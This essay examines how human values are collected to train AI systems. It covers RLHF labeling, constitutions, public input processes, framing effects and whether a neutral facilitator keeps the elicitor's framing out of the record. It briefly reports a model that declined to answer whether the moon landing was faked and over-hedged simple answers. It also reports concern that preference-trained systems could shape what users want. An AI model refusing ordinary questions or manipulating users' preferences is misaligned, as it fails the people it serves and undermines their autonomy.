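# Does a neutral facilitator keep the elicitor's framing out of human values collected for AI?

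## How human values are collected to train AI

In AI, value elicitation means asking people what they care about, or how they want an AI system to behave, and turning their answers into training material for the system. AI companies, universities and non-profit groups all do it. Participants may rank a chatbot's answers, talk to an interviewer, discuss in a small group or vote on one another's proposals.

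The elicitor is whoever designs the exercise for collecting people's values, including the questions, the materials, the rules and the form in which answers are recorded. The facilitator is the person or AI system that runs the conversation, and may or may not be part of the elicitor's team. Participants are the people whose values the elicitor wants to learn. The record is the output of the exercise that is used for training, such as a ranking, a statement, a principle, or a short description of something a participant values.

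### Where training needs a source of values

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This teaches it a lot about language but little about which of two possible answers a person should get. Developers have two main ways to teach it that in a second stage of training.

The first method uses human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to follow instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked sets of four to nine of the model's answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the researchers used such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. The difference between two scores represents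 the log odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer, so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. Finally, the language model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

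Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To limit costs, the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so a single person's view usually decided a contested comparison. The researchers say their own preferences also influenced the model, because they wrote the labelers' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

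The second method uses written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the version developed at the AI company Anthropic. A model answers a request designed to draw out something harmful, such as help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer using a principle drawn at random from a short list, the constitution, and rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the developers train the model on the rewritten versions. Next, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the better of each pair according to a principle. These choices replace the labelers' rankings used in the first method, although Bai and colleagues kept human labels for judging helpfulness. The constitution had only about ten principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way. They recommended that a larger set of stakeholders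 redo the work.

Constitutions have since grown longer and more central. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new one for its Claude models, which explains its reasons at length, whereas the earlier version was a list of separate principles. Claude uses the text to produce training conversations and to rank possible responses, and future versions of Claude learn from both. According to *Claude's constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, with contributions from others at the company and beyond and from several Claude models. Anthropic also sought feedback from outside experts. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Any employee may propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

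In either case, somebody has to supply values, by saying which answer is better or by writing down what "better" means. Bai and colleagues point out that a developer cannot avoid choosing principles and can only leave them hidden. OpenAI argues that intelligence can replace detailed rules where there is an objective test of success, as in mathematics, but does not settle which trade-offs to make between values, so an instruction like "be helpful and safe" is not enough even for a very capable model. Asking the public is one way to avoid leaving these choices to a few dozen contractors or employees.

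### The main formats

Elicitors have four common ways of asking, and they differ a good deal in how much a participant gets to say.

- In surveys and comparison tasks each participant works alone on items that the elicitor has prepared. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their choices.
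- In one-to-one interviews a person or a chatbot asks open questions and follows up on the replies. AI interviewers have made this possible on a scale that used to belong to surveys: Anthropic interviewed 81,000 Claude users with a tool built for the purpose, though for research on what people want from AI and not to write a constitution.
- Group dialogue brings participants together, usually with a facilitator, so that they hear and answer one another. The groups can be very small. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, held four workshops of about three hours with 12 researchers in all, who had spent the previous two weeks noting down moments when an AI assistant's response did not fit the situation.
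- In online voting participants agree or disagree with short statements and may add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation that went out to roughly 1,000 Americans: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

### One question from start to finish

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use the example of a user who tells a chatbot that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do. They took this question through most of the steps from asking people about their values to training a model, using an interview method they named Moral Graph Elicitation.

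As the elicitors, the researchers first chose what to ask about. They wrote three scenarios that they expected to divide people: the abortion request, a parent whose ten-year-old would not do his homework, and a user asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. Each participant picked one of the three. Someone with firm views on how a chatbot should answer an abortion request from a married woman of forty, or from a doctor asking on behalf of a patient, had no obvious place to express those views. In every format, the elicitor has to choose what to ask about. OpenAI selected its prompts in advance and lists this among the limitations of its study, since the selection shaped the feedback. It also used a model to write the answers that participants ranked.

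The elicitor also decides which population counts as the public and which differences within it to balance, within the limits of what a recruiting firm can offer. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a firm that supplies paid participants for studies, and matched them to the national population by age, sex and political affiliation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the study behind the online vote, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) could not balance their sample by race because they depended on their supplier's demographic tools. They also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot runs without the filter had produced poor data. That was a sensible reason, but the filter left people who had never read or talked about the technology with no say in its rules.

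Here the facilitator was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which asked each participant what a system like ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People's first answers are often slogans or rules, so the researchers instructed the chatbot to dig further, somewhat as in a Socratic dialogue, by asking questions without stating a view. If a participant opened with "Abortion is murder", it could ask about the good thing the rule protects, a time the participant lived by it, or someone they admire. Participants decided what to answer, but the chatbot picked follow-up questions to get the sort of answer the researchers had specified.

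The model also wrote the record, using a separate prompt to turn the chat into a card with a title, a summary and a list of what the participant pays attention to when choosing. On the abortion question, the listed items included whether a reply could encourage the person to make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and whether it could help her find people in her life with more experience. Participants could edit a card's content until they were satisfied, but they could not change its format, which had no place for a participant to say that a chatbot should simply follow a rule.

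Hundreds of cards must be merged before a training algorithm can use them. Klingefjord and colleagues call the merged result an alignment target, the data or document that a model then learns to follow. They removed duplicates, which left 85 distinct values, and asked participants whether a character who moved from one value to another in a short story by GPT-4 had become wiser. They then ranked the values from those judgments using PageRank, an algorithm first devised for ranking web pages. The elicitor's choice of counting method determined how much weight one value, "Informed Autonomy", received. It was the most common value among participants who had themselves considered an abortion. As judgments accumulated, it rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly under a plain count of votes.

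Other formats involve the same kind of decision with different tools. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the OpenAI team processed the criteria for good answers that participants in the 2025 study had rated or written. After cleaning, around 15,000 criteria remained, about 15 for each prompt. A language model, with human review, then rewrote and merged these into a short version with at most four criteria per prompt, all compatible with one another. The short version therefore can't include the opposing criteria that the long one can, and Hitzig and colleagues note that it often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. Arzberger and colleagues object to this tendency across the field, arguing that merging crowdworkers' judgments into a single signal flattens their disagreement.

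In the last step, the developer trains the model. Klingefjord and colleagues left this for later work but outlined a method. At each point in a conversation, software would look up the highest-ranked value for that context, people or a model would rate candidate answers by how well they reflect it, and the ratings would then be used in the usual training procedure of comparisons and reward. A developer can also decline to use parts of the record. OpenAI internally reviewed the changes that its participants' rankings suggested, then adopted some, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

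### Whether a neutral facilitator is enough

Many of these decisions could tilt the record towards the elicitor's own view of the matter, even if nobody intends it. Some elicitors try to prevent this by bringing in a neutral facilitator who asks open questions, states no opinion and helps a group look for common ground. The question is whether this keeps the record free of the elicitor's framing, meaning the way the elicitor chose to present the issue. In the abortion example, the facilitator was present for the conversation, but much of what shaped the result happened before or after it.

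The elicitor's framing matters because a model trained on a slanted record of people's values repeats the slant to users who never see the record. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that a single conversational agent may be talking with hundreds of millions of people. A slanted opinion poll also misinforms its readers, but they can compare it with other polls.

There is some evidence that small choices in collecting values affect how the trained model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their model hedged too much, sometimes giving several possible answers to a simple question with one fairly clear answer. They suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned this preference from the labelers. Huang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training two models that differed only in their constitutions,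 one written by Anthropic and one assembled from the public's votes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained at length why the evidence shows it was real, while the other declined to answer. The two models scored about the same on tests of language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, so their experiment shows that a constitution's wording can change a model's behaviour, but not how faithfully the model follows it.

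A record of values gathered from the public also carries an authority that a company's own rules lack. Hitzig and colleagues note beneath their sample criteria that these reflect the views of the surveyed participants, not those of OpenAI. That is accurate about who gave the ratings, but OpenAI chose the prompts, supplied six ready-made criteria for each participant to rate, and designed the procedure that cut the list to four. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that different prompts, populations or aggregation methods would have led to different criteria. A user told only that "the public" chose a chatbot's values can't know how much the company shaped that choice.

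## What it means for recorded values to carry the elicitor's framing

A record of a person's values carries the elicitor's framing if it would have been different had the elicitor or the facilitator presented the same matter to the same person in another way. The framing is the part of the record that changes with the presentation. Even if an elicitor chooses words carefully to be fair, other equally fair words might have produced a different record.

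### One choice in two wordings

The best-known demonstration of framing comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students in the United States and Canada to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die.

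| Version | Sure option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the sure option is the same in both versions, and so is the gamble. Yet most people chose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses, and that the wording determines whether they see the options as gains or losses. The researchers saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

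Each student saw only one version, so nobody can tell which students would have switched. But support for the sure option fell by 50 percentage points between the versions, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. If an elicitor had been collecting principles for an AI system, one version would have produced "prefer a certain rescue to a gamble" and the other something close to the opposite, and both would have been accurate descriptions of what a majority chose.

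The framing effect has largely survived later attempts to explain it away. Some researchers suggested that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, but *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, found that the effect survives more precise wording. Others pointed out that the sure option mentions only the survivors in one version and only the deaths in the other. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) traced part of the effect to such mismatches. When DeKay repeated the work in 2026 with 1,697 Americans, some framing effect remained even where the descriptions were matched and complete. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts the effect in the disease problem at about 0.6 standard deviations, and cites a similar figure from a survey of more than 100,000 people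 in 49 countries.

Not every framing effect is that large. Druckman (2001) points out in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* that the disease problem produces one of the strongest on record. Framing effects are weaker among people with firm attitudes on the issue, and they tend to disappear when people have to give a reason for their choice.

Druckman calls the disease problem a case of equivalency framing, in which two wordings are logically the same. In mid-1970s polls, about 22% of Americans would "forbid" a Communist to give a speech, but 44 to 48% would "not allow" it. In emphasis framing, the speaker draws attention to one relevant consideration instead of another. People judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether the speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. The order of questions can have a similar effect. When asked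 whether the United States should admit Communist reporters, 36% said yes, but 73% did after first answering a question about American reporters in Russia, which brought fairness to mind. Emphasis framing is probably the bigger concern in collecting values for AI, because an elicitor who introduces a topic has to mention some considerations before others.

### Framing, information, persuasion and lies

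Suppose an elicitor asks parents whether a chatbot should alert the family when a 15-year-old tells it about taking drugs. The facilitator could frame this as a question about keeping a child safe or about reporting a private conversation. Dana, an invented participant, leans towards alerts after hearing the first framing and against them after hearing the second.

The facilitator would be lying if they told Dana that the law already requires such alerts, knowing that it doesn't. A fact-check could catch that lie, but both introductions above would pass because they are true.

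If the facilitator had instead told her, truthfully, that the chatbot mistakes one joke in five for a confession, and she had turned against alerts, her answer would have changed because she had learned that the chatbot was less reliable than she had imagined. Informing participants is legitimate and often necessary, but a facilitator who gives only the facts that support one side is also deciding what to emphasise.

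Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, point out that listeners can learn something from a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent phrases. They count two wordings as equivalent in information only if a listener can infer nothing from that choice that bears on the decision. A parent who hears the word "reporting" may infer that the organisers dislike alerts, and may take that as a hint from people who know more about chatbots. The philosopher Fisher adds that people may not recognise two descriptions as equivalent, so many who respond to framing may not be irrational. This is a fair defence of Dana, but it doesn't help the elicitor much, because the organisers' dislike of alerts has still entered the record of Dana's values.

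Persuasion is an attempt to change somebody's mind, usually with arguments. Framing can be part of that, as when a campaigner picks a slogan, but it requires neither the intent nor an argument. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) includes accidental cases in its review. In one, participants read a press release about a study in which boys and girls had done equally well in mathematics. Those who read that "girls do just as well as boys" tended to think boys were naturally better at it, and those who read the reverse tended to think girls were. A writer could easily produce such a sentence while trying to promote equality.

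Flusberg and colleagues also argue that framing is unavoidable, because every message must take one form rather than another. An elicitor can write a more balanced sentence about chatbot alerts, such as one that mentions both safety and privacy, but it will still put one of them first and leave other things out, perhaps the harm from false alarms.

### Whether the values were there before the question

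People who study judgement have long disagreed about whether respondents already have finished answers in mind when they are asked a question. If they did, the elicitor's framing would not be very troubling, because it would be a kind of measurement error that a good enough question would avoid.

*The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by Slovic, opens with a joke about three baseball umpires that Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had used to illustrate three views of people's values. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that values exist in the way body temperature does and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says they "ain't nothing till I call them", which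 represents the view that people commonly build their values while somebody is asking about them. Psychologists call this third view constructed preference, and Slovic thinks the evidence fits it best.

Much of that evidence concerns how people give an answer, not only how the question is worded. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers first chose between two bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and one with a small chance of a large win. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the other one. According to Slovic, choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the amount that could be won, because the price and the winnings are both in money.

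The same thing happens with public policy questions. Researchers described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them directly, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to say which result reflects the public's real view of what a life is worth. Elicitors in AI face this problem whenever they decide whether participants should rank answers, rate them, or describe what matters to them.

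Economists disliked these findings, and some tried to make the preference reversals disappear. According to Slovic, two teams eventually succeeded, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can become consistent when they get practice and lose money by being inconsistent, but an hour's conversation about chatbots gives them neither the practice nor the financial penalty.

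Some answers do exist before people are asked, however. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are very critical of the data used in AI training, but they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one chatbot answer is clearly better than another. They are more doubtful about judgements of harm, political neutrality or good advice on a controversial subject. In those cases, people may build an answer from whatever considerations are on their minds, or give one without having any opinion, just to complete the task.

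The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff subtitled his 1991 paper *Value Elicitation* "Is There Anything in There?" He found that researchers in different fields make different assumptions about what there is to find when they ask people about their values, and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into the replies. The paper opens with two survey questions. One asks people how happy they are these days, and the other asks what they would have paid to avoid feeling tired on one occasion in the past month. Most people could answer the first without much trouble, but probably few had a price ready for the second.

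Fischhoff later took a middle position in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006), which argues that people can't know what they want in every possible situation and must construct specific preferences from more basic values. ("Labile" means easily changed.) People look for cues to help them do this, and those cues may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. On this account, Dana has long cared about her son's safety and about being able to trust people with a secret, but she has no ready-made view on whether a chatbot should alert a family about drugs. She forms one during the interview, using the facilitator's introduction as one of her cues.

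This seems the most plausible of the positions, at least for the questions that AI developers ask. It explains why answers can shift so much without implying that people have no values or that anyone could talk them into anything. It also means that framing will affect answers least when a question is familiar and most when it is new, as questions about how an AI system should behave often are.

An elicitor can't get a record free of framing by removing the frame, because for many questions people have no finished answer before they are asked. Slovic quotes an earlier paper, written with two colleagues, which said that people who design surveys on the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's similar argument that if patients form their preferences while a doctor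 explains the options, the doctor is helping to form them and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient. For MacLean, this takes a more involved conversation than usual. A doctor who gives only the bare facts still chooses which facts to give.

"Preventing framing" therefore needs a meaning other than "leaving the participant's view untouched".

### Two tests of a record

One possible standard is that the record should not depend on which of several fair presentations the elicitor used. The invariance test checks this by changing the presentation and seeing whether the record stays the same. Answers to the disease problem fail this test badly. Another is that participants should accept the record as their own. The endorsement test checks this by showing them the record and asking whether they do.

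Ghafouri and colleagues applied a form of the invariance test to existing training data. In one dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, and compared each person's ratings of the two. In about 71% of cases the ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

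Wording may not explain all of that. In a different dataset, one person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The people who rated the harmful requests never saw an identical request twice, so we can't tell how much their ratings would have varied even if the wording had stayed the same. The researchers also had to decide for themselves which requests were equivalent. Anyone who runs an invariance test has to make the same decision, and has to think of which changes in presentation to test.

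In an experiment by Druckman, students answered the disease problem either in its usual form or with party labels on the programmes. Without labels, support for the sure option was 68% when the wording described lives saved and 24% when it described deaths, a gap of 44 points. The gap shrank to 15 points (74% and 59%) when the sure option carried the label of the student's own party, and to 11 points (29% and 18%) when it carried the opposing party's. But the labels themselves had a large effect. In the version about lives saved, switching them moved support from 74% to 29%, about as much as the wording had moved it without labels. A researcher who varied only the wording would miss this effect and conclude that labels make people's answers much more stable. Druckman sees the labels as relevant information, which they may be, though he adds that they can also expose people to manipulation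 by party leaders.

Endorsement is attractive because it leaves the decision to the participant, but people agree rather easily. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps. One participant had picked a response explaining how the name Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

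These were strangers' texts on subjects the participants may not have cared about, and the page gave them nothing to compare. Wu cites earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. That is a higher rate, but people still accepted at least half of the false records as their own. Approval can also have lasting effects. Wu mentions a study in which secretly reversing people's recorded political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about AI systems trained to satisfy the preferences people express. If satisfaction is the only measure, a system that respects people's choices looks no different from one that has shaped what they want.

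The two tests can give opposite results. Dana's record fails the invariance test because it changes with the introduction. After the introduction about safety, it reads "A chatbot should get help for a child in danger." After the one about private conversations, it reads "A chatbot should keep what a young person tells it in confidence." Her record still passes the endorsement test, because she carefully reads whichever version she is shown and says it is what she believes. She holds both values, so she is neither confused nor just being polite.

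The elicitor asked Dana what a chatbot should do when the two values conflict, and the introduction determined the result. A defender of endorsement could say that nothing has gone wrong, since the record does contain something she truly values, but that doesn't settle which value should take priority. If the organisers used the same introduction with a thousand parents, they could truthfully report that nearly all of them had approved their records, but a sentence the organisers wrote would determine whether the model learned to send alerts.

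A record can also be stable even though the person does not accept it. Suppose the form allows only "always alert the family" and "never alert the family". Dana might pick "always" after either introduction because "never" frightens her, and then say that neither is her view. The problem comes from the form's two options, and changing the introduction would never reveal it.

Neither test is enough alone, but the facilitator could combine them by showing Dana both statements and asking how she would choose between them. She might say that the chatbot should keep a confidence unless the child's life is at risk. There is more reason to call that record hers than either of the others, because she accepted it knowing what the alternative was. It still carries some framing, since somebody chose which two statements to show her. An elicitor can reasonably aim for a record that stays the same across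 presentations that people on different sides would consider fair. Where the record does change, the elicitor can aim to have the participant settle it after seeing the difference.

### The parts of a record

It helps to break a record down into parts, because different remedies work on different ones. A simple model is:

record = participant's view + common framing + facilitator-specific framing + noise

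Suppose Dana has to say, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly she agrees that the chatbot should alert the family.

- The participant's view is what she would answer on average across a range of fair presentations. Say it is 50. For someone who has never thought about the question, this is not a number waiting in her head, and its value depends on which presentations count as fair.
- Common framing reaches every participant alike. The organisers' written introduction is about keeping children safe, and it raises everybody's answer by 12 points.
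- Facilitator-specific framing differs from one facilitator to another. Tom tends to ask follow-up questions about danger and adds 6 points. Ruth tends to ask about trust and takes off 6. Survey researchers have long studied such differences between interviewers.
- Noise is whatever varies for no systematic reason. Dana is tired and puts the slider 3 points lower than she would have done in the morning.

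With Tom as her facilitator, Dana's record is 50 + 12 + 6 − 3 = 65. With Ruth it would be 53.

Suppose that 400 parents take part, that their average view is also 50, and that Tom and Ruth each interview half of them. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points, it will typically shift the average by about 1 point, since 20 divided by the square root of 400 is 1. Tom's 6 points and Ruth's 6 points cancel out. The average record is about 62, and the 12-point difference comes from the common framing. Recruiting more parents wouldn't reduce that difference. It would also remain if Tom and Ruth were replaced by facilitators who added nothing of their own but used the same introduction.

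Comparing facilitators doesn't reveal common framing either. If Tom's parents average 68 and Ruth's 56, the 12-point difference comes from the facilitators, and the effect of the introduction cancels out. Two facilitators who get identical results may both be passing on the same bias. For the same reason, any habit that all the facilitators share counts as common framing. If a single chatbot interviews everybody, its habits count too, however much it resembles a human facilitator. To estimate the separate terms, researchers have to vary the presentation and the facilitator on purpose.

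The model is a simplification. Many records are sentences rather than numbers, and for those the plus signs only separate the sources of change. Framing will also affect some people more than others. A parent who has lived through this situation may not shift at all, while an undecided one may shift by 25 points. Noise may not cancel out as neatly as in the example, either. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, so inconsistent answers may also lean in one direction.

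An average can also hide an effect of the elicitor. According to *Measuring Labile Values*, an early report on people with poorly formed preferences, an elicitor can induce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgements. Random error is noise and systematic error is framing of one kind or the other, but extreme judgements are harder to classify. A facilitator who presses everyone to take a clear stand might move half of the parents from 50 to 80 and the other half from 50 to 20. The average would stay at 50, but the record would show a deeply divided public when several hundred people had been unsure.

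## What a facilitator can be neutral about

In the example of Dana, neither Tom nor Ruth states an opinion about chatbots. They only follow up on different things, yet her answer comes out 12 points higher with Tom than with Ruth. Somebody who sat in on either conversation could fairly call the facilitator neutral, and somebody who compared the two records could fairly disagree. People use the word for at least four things:

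- having no stake, which means that the facilitator gains or loses nothing by the result and does not mind which answer wins
- intending no influence, which means that the facilitator is not trying to move anyone towards a particular answer
- being neutral in conduct, which means that the facilitator states no opinion and favours no side by word or gesture
- being neutral in effect, which means that the facilitator's presence does not shift the record in any direction.

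### Three facilitators

Suppose eight parents meet to agree on what a chatbot should do when a 15-year-old tells it about taking drugs. Miriam, their facilitator, lost a nephew to an overdose and strongly favours alerting the family. She keeps this to herself, gives both sides the same time and asks them the same follow-up questions. She has a stake, but she does not intend to act on it and her conduct does not reveal it. Her effect on the record is hard to predict, because she might let a weak argument for alerts pass if it sounds obvious to her, or she might press her own side harder to make up for her views.

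Paul has no stake in what the parents decide, favours no side and does not try to influence them. But he always calls first on the most fluent speaker, because that gets a discussion going. If the two most fluent parents work in software and worry about privacy, they will open every round and the others will respond to their framing. Paul then shifts the record towards confidentiality without knowing it. In a group with a talkative paediatrician, the same habit might shift the record towards alerts.

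Lena reads out the organisers' question exactly as they wrote it: "Should a chatbot stay silent while a child is in danger?" She has no stake in the answer, does not intend to influence anyone, and adds nothing by tone or gesture, but the question itself favours one side. Her group's record probably leans further towards alerts than it would have with a fairer question. It would be unreasonable to blame Lena for this common framing, but her good conduct does not show that the record is free of it.

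An elicitor who wants to keep framing out of the record should care most about effect, but effect is the hardest of the four to observe. A stake is easier to check and is a useful warning sign, because moderators with a stake can abuse their control of the discussion. Spada and Vreeland (2013) report in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* that one of them saw moderators at public budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, try to sway the outcome by interrupting, shouting, arranging the agenda and threatening participants.

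It would also be unreasonable to demand that a facilitator have no effect at all. A facilitator should correct a parent's factual mistake, even though the correction may change the record. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) makes the same point about chatbots. Stray thinks developers could train a model to have almost no effect on how its users intend to vote, but such a model would have to hide good arguments from users, or even lie to them, whenever the truth might change their minds.

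Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, use a weaker standard. They studied deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material and discuss it in moderated groups. By their standard, deliberation is neutral if opinion does not consistently move towards the same ideology across issues, even if it moves a long way on any one of them. This can reveal unintended bias. For instance, they suggest that asking people to look for the common good might prime them to prefer collective solutions to individual ones. But applying the standard requires results from many issues, so it is of little use to an elicitor who has run one exercise on one question.

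### Neutral on content, active on process

Professional facilitators usually claim to be neutral only about the matter under discussion, which they call content. They take responsibility for the process, meaning the agenda, the order of speakers, the exercises and the way the group reaches a decision. The International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004) commits members to "stewardship of process and impartiality toward content". Members promise to set aside their personal opinions, to discuss any bias or conflict of interest before taking a job, and to minimise their influence on what the group decides. If the group needs a fact that only the facilitator knows, the facilitator may supply it after explaining the change of role. The association's definition of facilitation, which EKU (Eastern Kentucky University) quotes from a handbook by Roger Schwarz,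 adds that the facilitator must be acceptable to every member of the group, be "substantively neutral" and have no power to decide the matter.

This is mainly a standard of conduct. Miriam could meet it if she told the organisers about her nephew beforehand. The code states that any action a facilitator takes is an intervention that may affect the process, so it does not guarantee that a facilitator's effect will be neutral.

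A facilitator who is neutral about content can still affect it through the choice of process. Humber (2025), in *The myth of neutrality*, a short piece on the association's website, describes being neutral on content but never on process, because process determines who speaks and whose perspectives shape the outcome. If the facilitator of the parents' meeting opens with personal stories, the parents will probably hear about children who came to harm, because a secret that a chatbot kept without incident makes a poor story. If the facilitator opens with a list of arguments for and against, the parents may give privacy more weight. A facilitator could choose either opening without caring which side it helps.

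Under the code, a facilitator's clients include both the group and whoever hired the facilitator on its behalf, which creates a further difficulty when an elicitor does the hiring. If the group wants to go in a new direction, the facilitator should, under the code, help it move forward while "reconciling the original intent with the emergent direction". Suppose the parents decide that the real question is whether 15-year-olds should have such a chatbot at all. A facilitator who follows the code might spend part of the session bringing them back to alerts, because that is the topic the organisers wanted covered. This is reasonable professional behaviour, but it also puts the elicitor's framing into the record.

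### When influence is fair

A defender of the professional ideal can accept all this and reply that influence is a problem only if it is unequal. If both sides get the same questions and the same chance to speak, the process may affect the result without being unfair to anyone.

The political philosopher Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, develops such an idea for the state, whose citizens disagree about what makes a good life. He rejects two familiar tests of neutrality. Judging a policy only by its intentions is too lenient, because a government could give one church special privileges to keep the peace and still count as neutral. Judging it only by its effects is too strict, because almost every policy, including basic freedoms, helps some ways of life more than others. Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to give rival ways of life equivalent help or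 hindrance.

A philanthropist, for example, could give two projects equal sums, or give each whatever sum would make them equally successful. Only the first policy equalises treatment. Patten also imagines a town that opens a field to any team sport. Softball players benefit at once, but the town has too few cricketers to ever play a game. The town has treated the two groups equally even though the effects are very unequal.

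The reply works fairly well for speaking time. If both sides had equal time and most parents ended up favouring alerts, the result alone would not show that the facilitator had been unfair. It works less well for Paul, who could say that parents on either side were free to be fluent. Equal rules are a weak standard if one side finds them much easier to use. Evenhandedness, one of the strategies Patten describes for the state, suggests giving each group comparable help of the kind it needs. Paul could let everyone write down a view before anyone speaks. But encouragement is harder to compare than sums of money or minutes of speaking time, and a facilitator may not know whether a hesitant parent has had an equal share. Fair treatment also does not address Lena's problem, because she can treat both sides equally after reading out a slanted question.

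### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes asking people on each side to judge the resulting text, instead of judging the facilitator's inputs. The proposal concerns AI answers to controversial questions, but an elicitor could apply it to a record. A good answer is one that as many people as possible on each side would say includes their view fairly, with the same percentage agreeing on every side. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and presents it as a numerical version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. People judge only whether the text fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the text they want.

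Suppose the organisers show five draft statements to parents who favour alerts and parents who favour confidentiality, and ask whether each draft fairly includes their view. The percentages are invented.

| Draft statement | Parents for alerts | Parents for confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Argues only for alerts | 85% | 20% |
| Argues only for confidentiality | 25% | 88% |
| Says only that chatbots should treat young people with care | 40% | 40% |
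| Gives the best case for each side | 70% | 70% |
| Gives both cases and adds the story of an overdose | 78% | 66% |

Maximum equal approval selects the draft that gives the best case for each side. The vague statement about care is equally acceptable to both groups, but both like it less. The draft with the overdose story has a higher average, 72% against 70%, but one side likes it more than the other does. The size of the groups doesn't affect the choice. If four parents in five favoured alerts, 72% of all parents would feel included by the draft that argues only for alerts, slightly more than the 70% for the balanced draft. The rule would still select the balanced draft, because it counts each side's percentage separately.

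Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) state the rule more exactly in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They first discard any answer if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier. From these they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores.

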